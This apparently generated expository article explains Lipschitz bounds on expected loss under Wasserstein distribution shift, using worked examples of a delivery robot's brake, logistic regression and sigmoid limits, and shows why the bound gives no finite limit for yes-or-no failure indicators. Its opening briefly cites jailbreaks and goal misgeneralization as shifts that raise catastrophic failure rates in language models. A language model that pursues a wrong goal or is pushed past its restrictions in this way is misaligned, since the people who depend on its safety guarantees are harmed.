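# Lipschitz bounds on expected loss under Wasserstein shift, and why they break down for failure indicators

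## Expected loss, failure events and the distance between two distributions

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to test a system and the inputs it receives later. For example, a classifier tested on summer photographs may receive photographs of snow in January. Test results are averages over the test inputs, so they can become wrong once the inputs change. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) lists noise, blurring and rescaling as minor changes that can greatly reduce a machine-learning model's accuracy without troubling a person. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes two kinds of shift that can make catastrophic failures much more common in language models. One is caused by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and the other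 by goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training.

A classical theorem, the Lipschitz bound, limits how much the average loss can rise when the input distribution shifts. The rise is at most the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions times a constant that measures how abruptly the loss can change. The bound is not useful when the loss is a yes-or-no failure, which is the loss people usually have in mind when they worry about catastrophes.

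### Expected loss and failure probability

A loss function ℓ gives each input x a number that is larger the worse the system does on x. The reference distribution P is the distribution of test inputs, and the shifted distribution Q is the distribution of later inputs. The expected loss under P, written E_P[ℓ(x)], is the average of ℓ(x) weighted by each input's probability under P. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this quantity the risk.

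In this example, which uses invented numbers, a delivery robot brakes automatically. The input is the depth of water on the road, and the loss is how far the robot overshoots its stopping line.

| Water depth | Share under P | Share under Q | Overshoot | Failure indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 m | 0 |
| 1 mm | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 m | 0 |
| 2 mm | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 m | 1 |

The expected overshoot under P is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1 metres. Under Q, a wetter season, it is 2.0 metres.

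Suppose a pedestrian crossing begins three metres past the line, so that an overshoot of four metres is a failure and an overshoot of one metre is not. The failure set A is the set of inputs on which the system fails, here the 2 mm depth. The failure indicator is the function that equals 1 on A and 0 everywhere else. Its expected value is the probability of failure, which is 0.2 under P and 0.4 under Q. A failure probability is therefore an expected loss, with the failure indicator as the loss.

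*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses the same construction for classifiers. Its indicator is 1 when the model returns an incorrect response, and it defines the probability of failure as the proportion of incorrect responses over an infinite sequence of random inputs. Kumar and colleagues define accuracy as the expectation of the opposite indicator, which is 1 when the classifier is correct.

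*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) poses the problem for language models in the same terms, as the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a given distribution. It also describes a difficulty that arises even without distribution shift. If the true probability is far below 1/n, n random tests almost always show zero failures, so they cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

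### The distance between two distributions

The usual way to picture the distance between the dry-season P and the wet-season Q is to treat each distribution as a pile of sand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a coupling as an instruction for turning one pile into the other, specifying how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Formally, a coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution π of pairs (x, x′) in which x has marginal distribution P and x′ has marginal distribution Q. Most P and Q have many couplings, because there are many ways to move the sand.

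Let d(x, x′) be a distance between inputs. The cost of a coupling is the average distance that the mass travels under it. The first-order Wasserstein distance, or W1 distance, is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

W1(P, Q) = inf over all couplings π of E_π[d(x, x′)]

The infimum, written "inf", is the minimum cost over all couplings or, if no coupling reaches a minimum, the value that costs can approach from above. Gaspard Monge first studied such transport problems in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave them their modern form in 1942. Computer scientists often call W1 the earth mover's distance.

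In the simplest case, P puts all its probability on input a and Q puts all of it on input b. The only coupling carries everything from a to b, so W1(P, Q) = d(a, b). This is one reason to prefer W1 to other measures of difference. Kumar and colleagues note that when two distributions share no inputs, their total variation distance (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event) is 1 and their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Both values are the same however far apart a and b are.

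The brake example has three points, at 0, 1 and 2 mm. One plan turns P into Q, which has masses 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, by moving a share 0.3 of the mass from 0 mm to 1 mm and a share 0.2 from 1 mm to 2 mm. The average distance moved is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 mm. Drawing x and x′ independently from P and Q gives a larger average distance, 0.94 mm. No plan can average less than 0.5 mm, because the mean depth is 0.7 mm under P and 1.2 mm under Q, and the mean cannot change by more than the average distance the mass moves. So W1(P, Q) = 0.5 mm.

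### A long move of a little mass

If a transport plan moves a share p of the mass a distance D and leaves the rest in place, the average distance moved is pD. W1 is the smallest such average over all plans, so it is at most pD, with equality when no other plan has a smaller average. For example, if all the mass starts at one point, there is only one way to send a share p of it to a point at distance D, so W1 is exactly pD.

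The rule extends to mixtures. Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2024 survey that distances of this kind are jointly convex, so if Q is a mixture of P with weight 1 − p and another distribution R with weight p, then W1(P, Q) is at most p × W1(P, R). For example, if one per cent of next month's inputs come from a new group of users whose inputs lie at W1 distance 20 from the old ones, the whole distribution moves by at most 0.2.

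For a transport radius ε, the W1 ball around P is the set of all distributions within W1 distance ε of P. With ε = 0.5 mm, the ball around the brake's test distribution includes a distribution in which every road is half a millimetre wetter, one in which five per cent of trips meet water 10 mm deeper, and one in which one trip in two hundred meets an extra 100 mm, which is a flood. All three are 0.5 mm from the test distribution. Kumar and colleagues stress that a W1 radius caps only the average change, whereas the more common robustness guarantee caps the change to each input separately.

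Even when the input space is unbounded, a Wasserstein ball contains distributions that move a small amount of mass to any given input. Kuhn and colleagues count this as a strength in the 2019 tutorial, because these distributions can then give probability to "black swans", inputs unlike anything in the sample that would have devastating consequences. A Kullback–Leibler ball leaves out such inputs, because its distributions give no probability to events that have none under P.

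A Wasserstein ball may contain no distribution that attains the worst expected loss, because ever less mass can be moved ever further. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) illustrates this with a reference distribution that puts all its mass at zero. For the loss max(0, x − 1) and a ball of radius ε, moving a share 1/r of the mass to the point εr and leaving the rest at zero gives a two-point distribution at distance ε from the reference. Once εr exceeds 1, its expected loss is ε − 1/r, which approaches ε as r grows. No distribution in the ball reaches ε, because the loss is smaller than the distance moved at every point except zero.

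### The Lipschitz constant

A distance between distributions limits the change in expected loss only if the loss itself cannot change too fast from one input to the next. The Lipschitz constant L measures how fast it can change:

L = sup over x ≠ x′ of |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| / d(x, x′)

The supremum, written "sup", is the upper counterpart of the infimum. On a graph, L is the slope of the steepest line through any two points of the curve. For the brake, the overshoot rises by 1 metre as the water deepens from 0 to 1 mm and by 3 metres from 1 to 2 mm, so L over those three depths is 3 metres per millimetre of water.

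A linear score f(x) = w·x + b has the same gradient w everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant under straight-line distance is the length of w. For w = (3, 4), L = 5. The sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), peaks at 1/4 when t = 0, so L = 1/4. A sharper sigmoid σ(kt), with k > 1, has L = k/4.

As k grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function, which is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. For two inputs on either side of the threshold, a distance δ apart, the change in output divided by the distance is 1/δ, which grows without bound as δ shrinks. The step function therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and a failure indicator on a continuous range of inputs is a step function of this kind.

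### Everything depends on the metric

The function d is a metric, so it is symmetric, is zero only between identical inputs, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The mathematics doesn't determine which metric to use, and L, W1 and ε are undefined until we choose one.

Changing units doesn't affect the product of L and W1. If the brake's engineers measure water in centimetres, W1 falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and L rises from 3 to 30. Other changes can alter the product. Suppose a shift adds 1 to both coordinates of every input to the linear score with w = (3, 4).

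| How d measures a change in the input | L of the score | W1 distance of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any one coordinate | 7 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance | 5 | about 1.41 |
| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | 4 | 2 |

The score and the shift are the same in all three rows, but a statement such as "the guarantee holds up to a radius of 1" describes a different set of distributions in each row.

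An extreme choice of metric sets d = 1 between any two different inputs. Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2024 survey that W1 then becomes the total variation distance. Under this metric even a step function has L = 1. But a tiny change to every input can produce the largest possible distance, so the finite constant is of little use for the shifts that actually occur.

Researchers therefore tailor the metric to the shift. A visible change of colour moves an image very far in straight-line pixel distance but leaves its content alone. Kumar and colleagues instead define the distance between two images as the smallest setting of a colour, hue or brightness transformation that turns one into the other, or infinity if no setting does. They also put an infinite distance between examples with different correct labels, which assumes that the shift changes the images but never the correct labels.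 *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which compares current and historical arms of a trial, adds the distance between covariates (the background variables of each case) to the difference in outcomes, partly because this gives the outcome a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The choice of metric matters even when the theorem applies. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) point out that analysts often fix the distance in advance. If it fits the real pattern of error badly, the ball needs a larger radius to contain the true distribution, and it then also contains many implausible ones. The paper's method uses held-out data to reshape the distance and recentre the ball.

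### The question, and where the radius comes from

Suppose that Q lies within W1 distance ε of P, and we want to know how much worse the system can do under Q than under P. If the testers had inputs from Q, they could measure the expected loss directly. Usually they have none, because Q describes inputs from next year, from a new group of users, or from an attacker who has not yet chosen a method. They can instead hope for a bound that holds for every distribution in the W1 ball, but its guarantee covers Q only if Q is in the ball. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026), which treats the radius as a transportation budget, claims protection only when the true test distribution belongs to the ball.

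Someone has to supply ε, and there are two ways to obtain it in the literature. The first, used in the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, treats ε as an estimation error. The testers have N samples from an unknown distribution, and ε limits how far the sample can be from that distribution. This limit can be calculated from data and theory. With high confidence, the distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), where m is the number of input dimensions. Halving it takes 2ᵐ times as many samples, which is about a thousand times as many for ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as many for a hundred. Zhou and colleagues also derive ε from data, assuming that the calibration examples are independent draws from the population of interest. Neither calculation covers changes in the population after sampling.

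For that kind of drift, ε is an assumption. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* explicitly treats its radius as an assumption that the historical distribution lies within a stated distance of the current one. Past drift can inform the choice of ε. If successive winters have differed by 0.3 mm, then 0.5 mm is a reasonable guess for the next one, but tests on P cannot confirm it.

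A guarantee based on a finite test sample has to cover both the sampling error and the drift. Because W1 is a metric, the total distance is at most the sum of the two. With a sampling error of at most 0.1 mm and an assumed drift of at most 0.5 mm, the ball around the sample needs a radius of 0.6 mm.

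## The Lipschitz bound: proof, tightness and slack

The Lipschitz bound holds for any loss ℓ with a finite Lipschitz constant L and any shifted distribution Q within W1 distance ε of P:

E_Q[ℓ(x)] ≤ E_P[ℓ(x)] + Lε

### Proof from a coupling

Take any coupling π of P and Q and draw a pair (x, x′) from it, so that x is an old input and x′ is the place its mass travels to. Then

E_Q[ℓ(x′)] − E_P[ℓ(x)] = E_π[ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)]

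≤ E_π[L · d(x, x′)]

= L · E_π[d(x, x′)]

The first line holds because x has distribution P and x′ has distribution Q under any coupling. The second applies the definition of L to each pair, and the third takes L outside the average, leaving L times the average distance between x and x′. This bound holds for every coupling, so it also holds with the average distance replaced by its infimum over couplings, which is W1(P, Q) and is at most ε.

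The loss must have a finite average under P, but it doesn't have to be smooth, convex or positive, and the proof works for any number of input dimensions. Swapping x and x′ gives the same limit on how far the expected loss can fall, which is why Kuhn and colleagues write the bound with an absolute value in their 2019 tutorial.

For the brake, L is 3 metres per millimetre and W1(P, Q) is 0.5 mm, so the expected overshoot can rise by at most 1.5 metres. It actually rose by 0.9 metres, from 1.1 to 2.0. The 0.6-metre gap comes from the second line of the proof. The optimal transport plan moves 0.3 of the mass from 0 to 1 mm, where the overshoot rises by only 1 metre, but the proof treats it as rising by 3 metres, as it does from 1 to 2 mm.

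Logistic regression gives a more typical case. Let t be the model's score multiplied by the correct label, which is +1 or −1, so that a positive t means a correct answer. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has a slope between −1 and 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the score is linear with a weight vector of length 3, t changes by at most 3 per unit of straight-line distance the input moves. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the two constants, so the loss changes by at most 3 per unit as well. A transport radius of 0.02 therefore allows the expected loss to rise by at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. If the expected loss is 0.25 under P, it is at most 0.31 under every distribution in the W1 ball, provided that each input keeps its correct label as it moves.

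### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

Leonid Kantorovich and Gennady Rubinstein proved that W1 has a second description, which does not mention couplings:

W1(P, Q) = sup over all φ with Lipschitz constant at most 1 of (E_Q[φ(x)] − E_P[φ(x)])

The coupling proof shows that no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a gap in expectation larger than W1. There is also a function of this kind whose gap equals W1. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved this for distributions confined to a bounded region, and later proofs cover arbitrary distributions.

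In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues interpret the formula as the profit of a haulage firm. The firm sets a price φ for sand at every location, buys the old pile where it lies and sells the sand where the new pile will stand. The owner could instead move each unit of sand at a cost equal to the distance. To keep the job, the firm must therefore ensure that its prices at any two places differ by no more than the distance between them, which means that φ has Lipschitz constant at most 1. According to the theorem, the firm's highest possible profit equals the owner's lowest possible cost.

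For the brake, the 1-Lipschitz function φ(x) = x confirms that the plan is optimal, because the mean depths under P and Q differ by exactly 0.5 mm, the average distance the plan moves mass. The same check works for any computed W1 distance. The difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's means under P and Q can never exceed the average distance a plan moves mass, so if the two are equal, both the function and the plan are optimal.

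Duality shows that no better bound is possible from L and W1(P, Q) alone. For every pair of distributions with a finite W1 distance, there is a loss with constant L, equal to L times the best price function, that rises by exactly L × W1(P, Q). If the brake overshot by 3 metres for every millimetre of water, its expected overshoot would rise from 2.1 to 3.6 metres, the full 1.5 metres that the bound allows. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for learned models. They bound the excess loss of an ordinarily trained model in a new environment by L times the W1 distance from the old environment, plus a residual term. They also construct an example in which the excess loss grows in proportion to the shift.

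This kind of tightness is limited because the loss that attains the bound depends on both P and Q. Testers instead have one fixed loss and a ball of possible Qs, and they want to know whether the expected loss reaches the bound for any Q in the ball.

### When the bound is exact over the whole ball

For convex losses the answer is yes, or very nearly. A convex function is one whose slope never decreases along a straight line, such as the logistic loss. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues prove that if ℓ is convex with Lipschitz constant L, and inputs can lie anywhere in a space without boundaries, then

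sup over Q in the W1 ball of E_Q[ℓ(x)] = E_P[ℓ(x)] + Lε

Their proof constructs the bad distributions explicitly. It moves a share q of the mass a distance Δ = ε/q in the direction in which the loss eventually climbs fastest, and leaves the rest in place. The average distance moved is q × ε/q = ε, so the result stays in the ball for every q. The mass left in place contributes (1 − q)E_P[ℓ(x)], which approaches E_P[ℓ(x)] as q shrinks. The moved mass has a loss of roughly Lε/q once it is far enough away, so it contributes roughly q × Lε/q = Lε.

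This happens quickly in the logistic example. Suppose every test input has score 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, and keep the weight length at 3 and the radius at 0.02.

| Distance moved | Share of mass moved | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.0305 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0471 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.0586 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0599 |

The bound is 0.06. The rise in expected loss can get arbitrarily close to it but never reaches it, because the slope of the logistic loss is always below its Lipschitz constant. A linear loss reaches the bound when all the mass moves by ε in the steepest direction.

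In the worst case in the last row, one input in five thousand has a score of −300 and accounts for nearly the whole rise. The 0.06 is worth taking seriously if such an input is possible. Ruling it out would add information that the theorem does not use and allow a smaller bound.

Convexity is sufficient for exactness but not necessary. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves the same equality for linear models without it. The loss need not be convex near the data, as long as its slope approaches the Lipschitz constant for extreme scores. The paper's stated condition requires this at both extremes, which its own logistic example does not satisfy, but the proof uses only one.

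The Lipschitz bound applies to the whole distribution of losses as well as its mean. Applying ℓ to both ends of every move in a coupling gives a plan that moves the old loss values onto the new ones by at most Lε on average, so the distribution of losses moves by at most Lε in W1 distance. But a distribution of loss values within Lε of the old one may not come from any Q in the ball. *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2025) characterizes the losses for which the worst case over inputs always matches the worst case over loss values. For a broad class of risk measures that includes quantiles, the condition is that from every input, and for every step length r, some step of length at most r raises the loss by the full Lr. The absolute value of a linear score satisfies it. This condition is stricter than the one for the mean. The logistic loss fails it because it is nearly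 flat where the model is confidently right, even though the bound on its mean is exact.

Under a shift, the average loss over the worst cases can rise far more than the overall average. The mean loss among the worst share β of inputs is called the conditional value at risk in finance. For convex Lipschitz losses on an unbounded space, the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues gives its largest possible rise as exactly Lε/β, provided the inputs have a finite mean distance from the origin. The rise can be this large because the whole transport budget can go to that share. In the logistic example, the overall average can rise by 0.06, but the average over the worst one per cent can rise by 6.

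### Robust training and weight penalties

The exactness result has a consequence for how people train models. Suppose that a developer, instead of minimizing the average loss on the training data, minimizes the worst expected loss over a W1 ball around the data. This is distributionally robust optimization, and it looks much harder, since the ball contains infinitely many distributions. But for a linear model with a suitable convex loss of constant 1, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, show that it amounts to minimizing

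average training loss + ε × ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant of the linear score. They prove this for the logistic loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) and a smoothed hinge, on the assumption that labels never change. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights is one of the oldest defences against overfitting. Here the penalty is the price of the worst shift, and its coefficient is the transport radius.

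One logistic model has weight length 3 and training loss 0.25, and another has weight length 2 and training loss 0.26. With ε = 0.02 their worst-case losses are 0.31 and 0.30, so the second model is better. With ε = 0.005 they are 0.265 and 0.27, so the first is better.

The metric determines which norm appears in the penalty. For straight-line distance, the norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector. When distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, the norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the lasso penalty. Many developers penalize the squared length instead. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that robust training over a W1 ball does not produce the squared penalty, although penalizing the length or its square leads to the same models once the coefficient on each penalty is adjusted.

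In the analysis by Li and colleagues, robust training reduces the shift term from L times the distance between the old and new distributions to L times the distance between the ball and the new distribution, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. They also observe that most earlier guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. That requirement suits a developer worried about overfitting, but not one worried about drift.

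### Where the bound is loose

A loose Lipschitz bound still holds, so a guarantee based on it remains safe, but in some recognizable situations the slack makes the guarantee useless.

The simplest source of slack is a maximum on the loss. A loss that cannot exceed 1 and averages 0.25 in tests cannot rise by more than 0.75, but with L = 3 and ε = 0.3 the bound gives 0.9. The bound can also be far above the worst case when it is well below the largest possible increase. Suppose that all test inputs are at 0, and that the loss is 0 up to x = 1, climbs at 10 per unit to reach 1 at x = 1.1, and stays there. With ε = 0.05 the bound is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball has a share 0.05/1.1 of the mass at 1.1, which raises the expected loss by about 0.045, one eleventh of the bound. The bound is loose because mass must cross a flat stretch ten times as long as the sloped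 section before the loss starts to rise.

The bound is barely tighter if the loss has no maximum. Suppose the same loss keeps rising past 1.1 with slope 1. Moving mass farther then always increases the loss, but the short steep stretch matters less as the distance grows, and the worst-case increase in expected loss approaches only 0.05. So the slack comes from steep slopes in places where moving mass raises the loss little for the distance travelled.

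The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues contains an exact formula that makes "profitably" precise. For a loss without downward jumps at its peaks (the technical condition is upper semicontinuity), the worst expected loss over the ball equals

inf over λ ≥ 0 of ( λε + E_P[ sup over z of (ℓ(z) − λ·d(z, x)) ] )

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each test input x, the inner supremum is the largest value, over all z, of the loss at z minus the penalty for moving from x to z. If λ = L, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so the supremum is ℓ(x) and the formula gives the Lipschitz bound. The true worst case is smaller than this bound whenever a smaller λ is already enough to rule out most moves. In the example with a maximum, λ = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 is enough to keep all the mass in place, and 0.91 × 0.05 gives 0.045 again.

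We can sharpen the constant because x, in the second line of the proof, is always an input to which P gives some probability. This lets us replace L by the largest average rate at which the loss increases from any such input to any other point. For the example with a maximum, this is 0.91 instead of 10, and the resulting bound is exact. However, we have to know how the loss behaves in every direction around every test input, which may be a hard search for a neural network, whereas one global constant covers all inputs at once.

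Bounded input spaces cause slack for a different reason. The proof of exactness relies on moving some mass a long way, and a bounded space limits how far it can move. In the logistic example from the earlier table, the worst rise is 0.047 rather than 0.06 if no input can move further than 1. In the brake example, only three depths are possible. The worst distribution within 0.5 mm moves all the mass at 1 mm to 2 mm, then uses the remaining transport budget to move probability 0.1 from 0 to 2 mm. This raises the expected overshoot to 2.4 metres, compared with a bound of 2.6 metres.

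Real inputs often have known limits of this kind. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mention pixel intensities, which lie in a fixed interval, and blood glucose, which cannot be negative, and show how to include such limits in the calculation. For a linear model with a piecewise linear loss, such as the hinge loss, the exact worst case is then the solution of a finite convex optimization problem. The solution also gives the worst-case distribution, which testers can use as a stress test. No comparable method exists for general neural networks, so testers mostly use the global Lipschitz constant, which may itself be an overestimate.

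### The average gradient is an estimate

The worst slope can lie far from the data. The gradient of the loss at a test input gives the direction and steepness of its fastest climb there, and takes little compute to find. Multiplying ε by an average of the gradient lengths at the test inputs gives a smaller number than Lε. It is a reasonable guess at the change in expected loss under small shifts, but not an upper bound.

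The gradient version applies to the second-order Wasserstein distance, W2, which is the square root of the average squared distance that mass travels under the best coupling. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) describes the penalty from robust training as the Lipschitz constant of the loss for W1, and as the root-mean-square gradient at the data for W2. Gao and colleagues prove that robust training matches a gradient penalty asymptotically for a broad class of smooth losses, whereas it matches a weight-norm penalty exactly for linear models under W1.

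W1 and W2 treat rare, long moves differently. Under W1, a radius of ε allows a share ε/Δ of the probability mass to move a distance Δ, and the rise in expected loss can stay close to Lε however large Δ becomes. Under W2, moving a share q that far gives a distance of Δ√q, so the radius allows only a share (ε/Δ)². The expected loss then rises by at most Lε²/Δ, which vanishes as Δ grows. For a small W2 ball around smooth data, the most damaging shift moves nearly all the mass slightly, so the rise depends on the slope of the loss where the data already are.

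Two of the examples above show the estimate falling short:

- In the logistic example with every score at 0, the gradient has length 1.5 (half of the weight length), so the estimate for ε = 0.02 is 0.03. Moving every input by 0.02 already raises the loss by 0.0305, because the curve bends upward. Rarer and longer moves in the W1 ball take the rise towards 0.06, twice the estimate.
- In the example with the flat stretch, the gradient at the data is zero, so the estimate is zero for every radius. The W1 ball with ε = 0.05 contains a distribution with an expected loss of 0.045, and even the W2 ball of that radius contains one with about 0.002.

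The Lipschitz bound holds for both the W1 and W2 balls of radius ε. A mean distance never exceeds a root-mean-square distance, so every distribution within W2 distance ε is also within W1 distance ε. Gradient penalties can still improve a model during training, but it is wrong to report the gradient figure afterwards as the most the loss can rise.

### When the correct answer changes with the input

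For the brake, the loss depended only on water depth. For a classifier, it also depends on the correct label y. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the model f, and let L_ℓ bound how much the loss changes per unit change in the prediction. The shortcut L = L_ℓ × L_f can be badly wrong because it leaves out the label.

Suppose a model always predicts 0, while the correct label is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. The loss is the distance between prediction and label, capped at 1. If all of P is at −0.05 and all of Q is at 0.05, the W1 distance is 0.1. The predictor is constant, so L_f = 0 and the shortcut gives a bound of zero on the rise in expected loss. The expected loss actually rises from 0 to 1, the largest rise possible.

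The theorem still holds in this example. As a function of x, the loss is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. The mistake was to use the predictor's Lipschitz constant in place of the loss's.

The mistake also occurs in recent research. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, aim for a bound whose every term can be checked by computation. They assume covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. They also assume finite values of L_ℓ and L_f. Their Lemma 3.8 concerns the conditional risk g(x), the average loss at x over the possible labels there, and it states that g has Lipschitz constant at most L_ℓL_f. The proof writes the difference as

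g(x) − g(x′) = E[ℓ(f(x), Y) − ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x]

Both terms on the right average over the labels found at x. But g(x′) is by definition an average over the labels found at x′. The correct equation has an additional term,

E[ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x] − E[ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x′]

which measures how much the loss of one fixed prediction changes when the labels at x′ replace those at x. Nothing in the assumptions limits it. In the example of the constant predictor, the term the authors kept is 0 and the term they dropped accounts for the entire rise.

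Gokavarapu and colleagues recognize that labels can break the bound. In their counterexample, a constant predictor's risk jumps from 0 to 1, but they produce the jump by giving the same inputs new labels under Q, and they conclude that it cannot happen under covariate shift. The example with the flip at zero satisfies covariate shift, since one labelling rule applies throughout. P puts no mass at 0.05 in that example, so the labels there are arguably undefined under P, but the bound also fails when P does put mass there. If P puts 1% of its mass at 0.05 and Q puts 99%, with the rest at −0.05 in each case, the expected loss goes from 0.01 to 0.99, and the lemma's bound is still 0.01.

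One more assumption repairs the lemma, namely that the label probabilities themselves change gradually. With two labels, let η(x) be the probability of label 1 at input x, let L_η be the Lipschitz constant of η, and let M be the most that swapping the label can change the loss of any one prediction. The dropped term is then at most M × L_η × d(x, x′), and the corrected bound is

E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + ε(L_ℓL_f + M·L_η)

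Suppose that η rises linearly from 0 at x = −0.25 to 1 at x = 0.25, so that L_η = 2. The constant predictor now has an expected loss of 0.4 at −0.05 and 0.6 at 0.05. The corrected bound allows a rise of 0.1 × (0 + 1 × 2) = 0.2, which equals the actual rise. If the label instead flips abruptly, L_η is infinite and the bound correctly gives no finite limit. Because L_η depends on how the labels vary with x and not on the model, we cannot compute it from the network's weights, and estimating it takes labelled examples from near the boundary between the classes.

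The other solution is to change what counts as a small shift. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues measure the distance between labelled examples as the distance between the inputs, plus κ if the labels differ. Setting κ to infinity lets mass move between inputs but not change label, which makes L_ℓL_f a valid constant. This assumption underlies the logistic bound of 0.06 and the weight penalty above, as well as the image distances of Kumar and colleagues. Gao and colleagues defend it for tasks such as image recognition, where the recorded labels are correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider it untenable in most applications and prefer a finite κ, which lets the ball include distributions where a limited share of the labels has changed.

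With κ infinite, P and Q in the constant predictor example are infinitely far apart, so no finite radius covers the shift and the false guarantee disappears. An infinite κ also excludes some ordinary shifts. Mass keeps its label when it moves, so every distribution in the ball has the same label proportions, and a month in which the share of spam in someone's email doubles lies outside the ball at any finite radius.

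## Why the bound fails for a yes-or-no failure

In the constant-predictor example, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and the Lipschitz bound gives no finite limit. A failure indicator jumps the same way at the edge of the failure set, so the bound gives no finite limit on a failure probability either, however close P and Q are and even if no label changes.

### The infinite constant

If one input fails and another is safe, their indicator values differ by 1. By the definition of L, 1 ≤ L × d(x, x′), so if L is finite, every failing input must be at least 1/L away from every safe one.

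Most continuous input spaces have no such gap between safe and failing inputs. Suppose a straight line joins a safe input to a failing one and is divided into steps shorter than 1/L. The indicator is 0 at the start of the line and 1 at the end, so it must differ between the two ends of some step. Those ends are less than 1/L apart, which contradicts the requirement for every finite L. The same result holds in any connected space, meaning a space in one piece, unless the system never fails or always fails, because then the indicator is constant.

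Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for classifiers in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Every Lipschitz function is continuous, so no classifier that gives more than one answer can be Lipschitz. When researchers call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that the continuous scores it uses to pick an answer are Lipschitz.

The brake example escaped this problem only because it had three possible depths. The nearest safe depth is 1 mm from the failing one, so the indicator has L = 1 per millimetre. With ε = 0.5 mm, the bound on the failure probability is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the true worst case is 0.6. Real water depth varies continuously. If a gauge rounds it to the nearest 0.01 mm, the gap shrinks to 0.01 mm, L rises to 100 and the bound becomes 50.2, although the brake is no different. Without rounding, L is infinite. (Text is discrete, so indicators on text also have a finite constant.)

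When L is infinite, the right-hand side of the Lipschitz bound is infinite for every positive ε, so the bound holds trivially for any two distributions.

### The two-point example

Two very simple distributions show that the failure probability can change abruptly. The infinite bound alone does not show this, because the proof might be loose.

Let P put all its mass on an input at distance t from the failure set A, and let Q put all its mass on the nearest input in A. Then W1(P, Q) = t, but the failure probability is 0 under P and 1 under Q.

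No constant C guarantees that the failure probability rises by at most C × W1(P, Q). In the example, the distance is t and the failure probability rises by 1 for every positive t, so the bound would require 1 ≤ Ct, which is false whenever t is below 1/C. A constant of a million fails at t = 10⁻⁷. A multiple of the square root of the distance also fails, as does any other function that tends to 0 with the distance, because it drops below 1 when t is small enough.

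### A step as the limit of steeper sigmoids

Suppose that each input x is a number, that the system fails when x ≥ 0, and that P puts all its mass at x = −0.5. We replace the failure indicator, a step at x = 0, with the sigmoid σ(kx), whose Lipschitz constant is k/4. For a transport radius of 0.01, the bound and the true worst case are as follows.

| Loss | Lipschitz constant | Rise the bound allows | Largest true rise |
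|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, k = 10 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Sigmoid, k = 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.0182 |
| Sigmoid, k = 1000 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.0197 |
| Step | infinite | infinite | 0.02 |

The last column comes from the exact formula with the multiplier λ. For the step, the worst-case shift moves 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of the mass to the edge of the failure set. For a sigmoid, the mass has to travel a little past the edge before its loss is close to 1, so the same budget moves slightly less of it. This extra distance shrinks as k grows, and the true rise approaches 0.02.

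The bound is loose for the same reason as in the earlier example with the flat stretch. At k = 1000, nearly all of the loss's rise from 0 to 1 happens in a band about 0.01 wide, while the mass moves half a unit. Once k reaches 400, the bound allows the expected loss to rise by 1 or more, so it no longer restricts the loss.

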